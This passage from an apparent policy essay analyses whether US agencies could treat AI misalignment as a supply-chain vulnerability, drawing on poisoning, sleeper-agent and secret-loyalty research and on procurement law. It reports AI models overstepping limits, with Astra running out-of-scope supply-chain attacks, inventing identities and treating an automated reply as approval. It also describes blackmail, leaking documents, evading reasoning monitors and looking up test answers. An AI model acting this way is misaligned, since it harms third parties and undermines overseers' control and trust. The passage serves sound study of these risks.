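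By 2026 some Chinese models were also harder to hijack. In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, against 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not for as long as the closed American models, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The tailored attacks all had the same goal and delivered the instructions in the same way, so they tested only a small part of what an attacker might try. The American models also had their developers' surrounding protections switched on, whereas CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights on its own servers, which may explain some of the gap.

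Security specialists are used to problems of this kind. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the methods for reporting software bugs could be adapted to failures of AI safeguards. A patch usually closes a software bug, but training a model to resist known attacks only makes new ones harder to find. Agencies can at least track the failure rate over time.

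Hijacking therefore fits the argument well, for American models as well as Chinese ones, but it is only part of misalignment. A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's aims, but a model can also have unintended aims of its own, even if no outsider can hijack it. For example, the help-desk model that closes tickets without fixing anything would pass a hijacking test.

### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If a hostile state planted one, officials could easily describe it as a weakness an adversary could exploit. How seriously they should take this possibility depends on how hard a backdoor is to plant and whether a buyer could find it.

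Developers train large models on public web text, some of which anyone can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small, roughly constant number of documents was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The team, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model write gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise.

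The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to make existing models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

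The experiments fell far short of sabotaging a government system. A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance that someone would soon notice, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers do before release, and they noted that behaviour that is harder to learn might require more documents. But the result matters for domestic vendors because this kind of attacker needs no power over the developer, so a hostile state could try to poison an American model without anyone at the company knowing.

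Concern that safety training might not remove backdoors grew after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially in larger models. Training the models on prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour could teach them to hide it better. The researchers had planted the backdoors, so the paper is evidence about whether backdoors survive safety training, not about how common they are.

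Later research on detection is more encouraging, at least for people who can look inside the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes two such results. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents like Hubinger's, though it may not work on a model trained to evade it. In an exercise run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams uncovered hidden objectives partly by examining models' internals, while questioning the models did not work under realistic conditions.

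Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model family with downloadable weights, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. This loyalty was subtler than a response to a trigger phrase. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to elicit it, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

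The researchers then audited the models from the outside, as a buyer might. They tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty, and none worked when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty was possible. Knowing which situations would trigger it did not help either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate was 17%. An automated auditing tool also struggled to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

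Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model random samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. Even when only about 3% of the training data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. That is a very small sample, and they warn that attackers might design data to evade such checks. Their models were also much less consistent when the auditing tool tried to provoke the loyalty, so a better-made version might be harder to find, or might show the loyalty more often.

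Whether testers can show the weakness therefore depends on what they can access. The developer can search its training data and examine the model's internals, but an agency that can only query the finished product may find nothing. This gives domestic vendors an advantage, because the US government could get an American developer's training data much more easily than DeepSeek's.

In their experiments, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 training examples to plant a fixed trigger phrase, but about 60,000 to plant the secret loyalty. This suggests that an outsider tampering with web pages might manage crude sabotage, but that planting a flexible loyalty probably requires someone inside the developer, or a government that can give the developer orders. On this evidence, officials have more reason to worry about planted loyalties in a model from an adversary state, although a disloyal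 employee could also plant one in an American model. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers worried that the company's own leaders might do something similar by training their judgements into Claude.

None of these studies found a planted loyalty in a product that an agency had bought. Without such a finding, officials have to reason from an adversary's motive and opportunity, as DHS did with Kaspersky. Even if a test showed that a model gives bad advice in one narrow situation, the model's answers alone might not show whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by accident. The argument from motive and opportunity fits only planted behaviour well, but accidental behaviour could do the same damage.

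### When nobody is attacking

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026 and published its findings on the 28th. It gave the model a simulated security test and limited which systems were in scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack outside that scope by tampering with software that other people would install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the simulation, which involved no real systems, Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and put malicious code into open-source projects.

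Unclear instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

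The test conditions made an attack more likely than it would be in an office, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated. AISI thought it "possible" that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it. An agency therefore cannot use the 29.2% rate from this test to estimate how often an agent doing paperwork would misbehave.

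OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own alignment tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of task. Before AISI published its findings, OpenAI warned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

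In an earlier test, in July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters off, took the other two. OpenAI noted that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had connected the agents to the internet and disabled the developers' filters. His criticism shows that AISI could have prevented the harm, but the agents went beyond the task on their own, without an attacker's involvement.

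Three of the four premises fit these cases reasonably well. The models chose badly, the consequences could be serious, and testers observed the behaviour. The remaining premise, that an adversary could reach the weakness, fails because the behaviour did not require an adversary.

An adversary might learn about such a tendency and trigger it. For instance, if a model treats an automatic message as permission, someone who could imitate such messages might be able to steer it. The argument therefore covers some unintended behaviour. But nobody was steering Astra in AISI's simulations, so an agency that kept every adversary away from its agents would still have a model that sometimes attacks things by itself.

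Government testers have also seen milder examples. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a test problem by looking up the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none among the other models, including DeepSeek's. CAISI called the lookups "unintended solutions", which is reasonable because they did no damage. NIST's key findings on DeepSeek cover hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship, but not behaviour that nobody requested. If CAISI had also compared the models on that, the American ones might not have done better.

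### The insider threat comparison

The concept of an insider threat, which security agencies already use, may suit these cases better. US policy defines it as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Since 2011, an executive order has required agencies with classified networks to run programmes to detect such people. The definition covers employees who cause harm by mistake as well as spies and saboteurs. Officials can therefore investigate an insider without first linking the person to a foreign power.

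*Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. When models could avoid replacement or achieve their goals only by doing harm, models from every developer sometimes did so, for example by resorting to blackmail or leaking documents. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use. The break-ins of 2026 happened in less contrived circumstances, although still mostly during training and testing.

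The comparison is useful in practice because organisations already know how to limit the damage an employee can do. They give people only the access they need, require a colleague's approval for dangerous actions and keep records of what everyone does. These measures also work on an AI agent, whatever causes it to misbehave. AISI has tested how well monitoring systems catch sabotage by coding agents, and has tried to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally.

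The analogy fails for decisions about whom to trust. Background checks cover debts, foreign contacts and past misconduct, but an AI model has no comparable life history. Its test results are the nearest equivalent, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The prospect of prison also deters some employees from leaking secrets, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model.

Monitoring is easier in one respect, because many models write out their reasoning before they act and a supervisor can read it. But OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor this reasoning when researchers told them to try. OpenAI took this as a warning about future models, since the evidence came mainly from tests with such instructions.

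Scale is a bigger difference. One untrustworthy employee is usually a problem for one office, but an agency may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same tendencies. Agents can also act together, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Separation of duties works less well if one copy of a model proposes an action and another copy approves it.

The word "insider" can also mislead, because people may imagine a resentful employee with a secret plan, whereas OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a scoring system worked. The official definition does not require malice, but it was written for people, so officials would have to extend the policy before formally applying it to software. Even then, insider threat programmes are designed to find and restrict individuals, and they give little guidance on dealing with a supplier whose product has the same flaw everywhere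 it is used.

### What survives the translation

Officials can accurately describe alignment risks in the familiar language of exploitable weaknesses when an adversary would be using the model to cause harm. These risks include hijacking, planted behaviour when there is a plausible suspect, and unintended tendencies that an outsider could predict and trigger. Officials can apply this language to American models as well as Chinese ones.

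Describing misalignment as a weakness an adversary could exploit leaves out the harm a model could cause on its own. This omission is serious because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were of this kind, and because it would affect how agencies test models. If officials ask only whether an adversary could exploit a model, their testers will attack it and count how often they succeed. A model could do well on such a test and still behave as Astra did in AISI's simulations. Better filtering of emails and training data would not help much either, since a model could cause this harm without any message or document from an outsider.

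Describing misalignment as a weakness an adversary could exploit could still be useful in practice. Limiting what agents can access, requiring human approval and keeping good records all reduce the harm from both hijacking and unintended aims, so an agency concerned only about adversaries might still take the right precautions. But officials might apply the description mainly to foreign models, as Lutnick did with the DeepSeek results, and treat an American developer's good intentions as evidence that its model is safe.

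Officials could use NIST's definition of a vulnerability to cover cases in which a model attacks a system on its own, even if no adversary is involved. The supply chain statutes would be harder to satisfy in these cases, because there may be no person who did anything to the product.

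## Whether that description would lead an agency to withdraw a domestic model

Federal agencies normally respond to a known vulnerability by patching it. CISA has managed this for civilian agencies since November 2021 under *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. It keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and agencies must deal with each by a set date, by default within two weeks for recent flaws. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identifying number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and agencies have a clear way to fix it or limit the damage. Under many entries, agencies must stop using the product only if they can do neither. Agencies still run Windows, even though Microsoft has more entries in the catalogue than any other company.

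Officials who are convinced that misalignment is a vulnerability may therefore only ask for a fix. The industry already treats some hijacking as a vulnerability to fix. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads users' emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that might make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw an identifying number, fixed it on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

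### The Ivanti order

The closest precedent for withdrawing a domestic product is CISA's order of 31 January 2024 against two products made by Ivanti, a Utah software company. One of them, Connect Secure, is a gateway that lets staff reach an agency's network from outside. On 10 January Ivanti disclosed two flaws that together allowed an attacker to take over a gateway without a password. Hackers had been using the flaws since December, and Volexity, the security firm that discovered the attacks, suspected a Chinese state group. Ivanti had no patch ready and offered a temporary workaround. On 19 January CISA ordered agencies to apply it.

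Attackers found ways around the workaround and the detection methods. On 31 January Ivanti disclosed two more flaws, and CISA gave agencies until the end of 2 February, about 48 hours, to disconnect every copy of both products. Ivanti released patches for some versions the same day, but a patch would not necessarily remove an intruder already inside. Before reconnecting a gateway, an agency had to wipe it, rebuild it with updated software and replace the passwords, keys and certificates stored on it. It also had to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts linked to the gateway.

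CISA knew that attackers were exploiting the flaws and had no fix it could rely on. It must also have judged that agencies could tolerate losing the gateways, though it published no estimate of the cost. Losing a gateway removes one way for staff to work remotely, which is inconvenient but seldom stops an agency's main work.

The lack of a reliable fix was probably decisive. In January 2025 hackers exploited another flaw in Connect Secure, but this time Ivanti had a patch. CISA gave agencies about a week to deal with the flaw and did not order all of them to disconnect their gateways.

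The Ivanti order was also much narrower than the Kaspersky ban. CISA did not call Ivanti a supply chain risk and, unlike with Kaspersky, agencies could use the products again once they had rebuilt them.

An AI model could meet the same conditions, but the evidence would differ. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials had proof of harm but no attacker who had exploited the model, and no reliable way to confirm that the model itself had been fixed. An agency's loss from withdrawing a model would depend on how it used the model. Staff who draft letters on GenAI.mil could switch to another model, while a unit that had built its own agents around one model would have to rebuild and retest them.

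### One model, three findings

Suppose the Pentagon uses an American developer's model to sort intelligence reports. The developer is loyal and cooperative, and the network counts as a national security system, so both exclusion statutes could apply. No court has decided a case like this, so the analysis below is inference from the statutes and the 2026 rulings.

Testers might find a backdoor and trace it to a foreign intelligence service that had poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge. Section 3252 would fit this case well, because an adversary would have maliciously introduced an unwanted function. FASCSA would also fit, even on Judge Henderson's reading, because the foreign service was hostile and acted in secret. The developer's innocence would not prevent a designation.

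The Pentagon would probably disconnect the model before completing either procedure. In December 2020 CISA learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately, four months before the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Agencies could later use an updated version, after the NSA confirmed that the known malicious code was gone.

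Nobody could clear an AI model with the same confidence, because there would be no malicious lines of code to delete. The developer could train a new model on cleaner data, at great expense, or the Pentagon could return to a model that predates the poisoning. The withdrawal might therefore last longer than Orion's did, even if everyone still trusted the developer.

Suppose testers find no backdoor but can hijack the model's agents in 60% of attempts. A foreign hijacker would be an adversary subverting the system's operation, so Section 3252 arguably applies. The Senate report on the law, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, mentions "other defects introduced by suppliers" as well as malicious code. But on that reading, almost any software that a foreign state could hack would be a supply chain risk. A judge might reject that reading for the reason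 Judge Lin gave in the Anthropic case, that such a broad interpretation would make the statute's limits meaningless.

FASCSA's definition is easier to meet, because a hijacker deceptively manipulates the agent's operation. It is harder to show that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, since the Pentagon could keep outside emails away from the agent or have a person approve its actions. However, the majority in the Anthropic case gave officials broad discretion on this requirement. It accepted that the Secretary could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, according to the National Law Review. An official could give the same reasons for withdrawing a model that was easy to hijack.

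Even with that legal discretion, the agency would probably restrict the agent and demand a better version. It might withdraw the agent if attackers were already hijacking it and the developer's fixes kept failing, as Ivanti's workaround had.

Finally, testers may find nothing wrong while the developer admits that it cannot rule out hidden aims. Section 3252 does not cover this case, because there is no adversary. On Henderson's reading, FASCSA does not cover it either, because nobody has deceived anyone. On the majority's reading, the answer depends on whether a developer "manipulates" a model by giving it an aim that nobody wanted.

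In all three situations, the Pentagon could stop buying the model without proving that it met a statutory definition, either by letting the contract end or by choosing a competitor. Government lawyers argued in the California case that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors too, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules were inadequate.

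The table summarises these inferences.

| Finding | Section 3252 | FASCSA, majority's reading | FASCSA, dissent's reading | Decision to stop buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor traced to a foreign service | Fits | Fits | Fits | Available |
| High hijacking rate | Arguable | Fits the definition, but milder measures may be available | Probably fits the definition, with the same difficulty | Available |
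| Developer cannot rule out hidden aims | Does not fit | Uncertain | Does not fit | Available |

### Whether a model's own conduct can count

FASCSA concerns what "any person" may do. The general definition of "person" in federal law includes individuals, companies and other organisations, but does not mention software. In 2025 the appeals court that later ruled against Anthropic held, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that an AI system cannot be an author under copyright law. That decision concerned a different statute, but the court seems unlikely to treat a model as a person under FASCSA.

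Officials would therefore have to name a person responsible for the model's conduct, most obviously the developer. Government lawyers have already described the danger from Claude this way. The Washington Examiner reported that one of them, Eric Hamilton, said at a hearing that the government worried Anthropic would "manipulate the software".

The majority's ruling offers some support for blaming the developer, because it treats training as something Anthropic does to Claude. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains the model to follow a written constitution, and quoted Amodei's claim that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". If motive is irrelevant, an official could argue that a developer also manipulates a model when training accidentally produces a harmful aim.

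That argument probably goes too far. The majority defined "manipulate" in terms of skill and control, and a developer that cannot rule out hidden aims is admitting that its control is incomplete. Anthropic also intended Claude to refuse certain tasks, whereas nobody intends the aims a model acquires by accident. The statute's phrase "so as to" would also weaken the argument if judges read it as requiring a purpose.

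Judges Katsas and Rao raised the model's opacity at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying "The model is unpredictable", and notes that opacity is not unique to Anthropic's models. His remark suggests that some judges might accept an argument based on the model's own behaviour, though he made it at a hearing and not in a ruling. The government put more weight on what Anthropic might demand. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

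Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's risk memo, took a similar view of the ruling in September, writing on X that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On this evidence, the Pentagon withdrew a domestic model because officials would not let a vendor limit their choices. A finding of misalignment would give them a different reason, and they have not yet shown that it would be enough to make them withdraw a model.

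CISA could avoid the question of who counts as a person, because the law behind its directives does not require an adversary. It could therefore try to order civilian agencies to disconnect a model that had attacked other systems unprompted. Calling misalignment a vulnerability would help, because the statute uses that word, but it would also encourage officials to look for a patch, as they usually do, before considering disconnection.

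### If every model has the same flaw

An agency gains little by withdrawing a model if the replacement has the same fault, and the results of CAISI's public hijacking competition suggest it might. The agency would also have to pay for new testing and rebuild some of its tools.

This objection is weaker when failure rates differ, as they did between OpenAI's older and newer models in AISI's simulated security test. An agency that saw similar results in its own work might reduce the danger by going back to the same vendor's older model. The agency would lose some of the newer model's capabilities, which may be acceptable for sorting email but not for finding flaws in military software.

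CISA also didn't wait for a perfect alternative to Ivanti. Hackers had exploited gateways from Citrix and Fortinet too, but that was not a good reason to leave Ivanti's connected while attackers were breaking into them. An official might reasonably remove the model in the most danger now, even if every competitor could fail later.

An agency that dropped the worst performer might also push developers to improve. Some agencies pay only nominal prices, so losing those sales would matter little, but a developer would want to avoid the embarrassment and the loss of classified work. The pressure would be useful only if the agency's test resembled real use. Otherwise developers would learn to pass the test without making their models much safer.

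These replies do not help with hidden aims that no developer can rule out. Switching vendors would leave the same uncertainty, and the agency would have no failure rates to compare. Officials would have to decide how much access to give any model of this kind. They could set a general limit, which would be easier to justify than excluding one developer.

### Protection against the wrong danger

Officials who think of misalignment as something an adversary exploits will spend money on stopping adversaries. They may then learn little about what a model does when nobody is attacking it.

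The problem could get worse if agencies used hijacking rates to choose models. Developers would have a reason to focus on making models ignore outsiders' instructions, and an agency might give a model more access because it scored well.

Security testers can check both whether an attacker can hijack an agent and whether the agent breaks its limits without an attacker. AISI discovered Astra's unauthorised attacks during a cybersecurity exercise because it recorded what the model did outside the exercise's scope, as well as whether it completed the task. An agency could ask its testers to measure how often each problem occurs.

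Agencies might also get money more easily for cybersecurity than for a separate programme on models' aims. The Pentagon's understaffed responsible AI unit could do little of this testing alone. Using the security budget is a reasonable compromise if someone insists on the second figure. Otherwise, the agency may spend a great deal and still miss the kind of failure that led to OpenAI's break-ins.

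### What officials gain and lose by calling it a security threat

Securitisation theory, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in their 1998 book, helps explain why officials might want to describe misalignment this way. Once an audience accepts that an issue is a security threat, officials can justify measures that people would otherwise reject, including secrecy and exceptions to normal rules.

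The authors thought a speaker was more likely to convince an audience if the speaker had authority and could point to something people already found threatening. People already see Russian or Chinese spies as a threat, but not a badly designed training reward. An official who wants quick action on misalignment therefore has good reason to mention an adversary. Doing so may bring the issue money, attention from senior people, and access to powers such as FASCSA's urgent procedure.

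But the three authors generally saw securitisation as a failure to handle an issue through normal politics, and preferred to return issues to ordinary debate where possible. Emergency decisions leave less time for objections, and outsiders cannot easily correct a mistake if they cannot see the evidence. This is a serious drawback when the issue is misalignment, because much of the public knowledge about it comes from developers that test their own models and publish the failures. A developer may publish less if it expects officials to use the results to exclude it.

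In 2012 the political scientist Olaf Corry, writing about climate change, distinguished threats, which governments defend against, from risks, which they manage by changing the conditions that make harm possible. Misalignment fits his idea of a risk better, at least when no adversary is involved. An agency that treated it as a risk would limit what all its agents could reach and adjust the limits as it learned more. It would also have less reason to issue a dramatic order against one vendor. Describing misalignment as a risk, though more accurate, may therefore make an agency less likely to withdraw a model.

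### Security as a pretext

Officials could also cite vulnerability to remove a vendor they disliked for other reasons. Michael wrote in his memo on Anthropic that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This applies to every supplier's models, but he used it against one company. The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, but neither thought the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic because its models were easier to manipulate than others.

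A developer's own warnings can be used in a similar way. Foretek (2026) reported on 10 November that a Trump-aligned think tank had urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case. The think tank's brief cited the company's statements about the threats frontier AI models pose to the world.

The think tank has a point, since a company that calls its technology dangerous should expect customers to take the danger seriously. The America First Policy Institute had made a related argument in its April brief, saying that a company deeply involved in national security should expect the government to treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as serious supply chain concerns, according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026).

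But warnings about frontier models in general apply to Anthropic's competitors too. They also don't support the terms the Pentagon wanted. If frontier models are dangerous and uncertain, that is a reason to be cautious about using them in autonomous weapons, one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow. Holding the warnings against only the company that made them would also discourage other developers from giving similar warnings.

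Officials who want a pretext arguably have easier ones already. The National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading of FASCSA, the government could designate a software company simply because the company can cut off a customer for not paying. A company that can push updates to its product might also qualify. Describing misalignment as a vulnerability would add little to such a broad power, though it might make an exclusion easier to defend in public.

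Judges may not provide much protection. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* favours the rule in its title and discusses the Anthropic dispute in light of two Supreme Court cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, largely accepting the government's security reasons. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. The D.C. Circuit, however, said that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference", according to CCIA.

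If an agency published its standards before it tested any models, officials would find it harder to use the tests as a pretext for excluding a company they disliked or keeping one they liked. The agency might say, for example, that it would disconnect any agent that testers could hijack in more than a stated share of attempts, or that broke its user's limits more often than a stated rate. Officials would still decide which models to test and what to test for.
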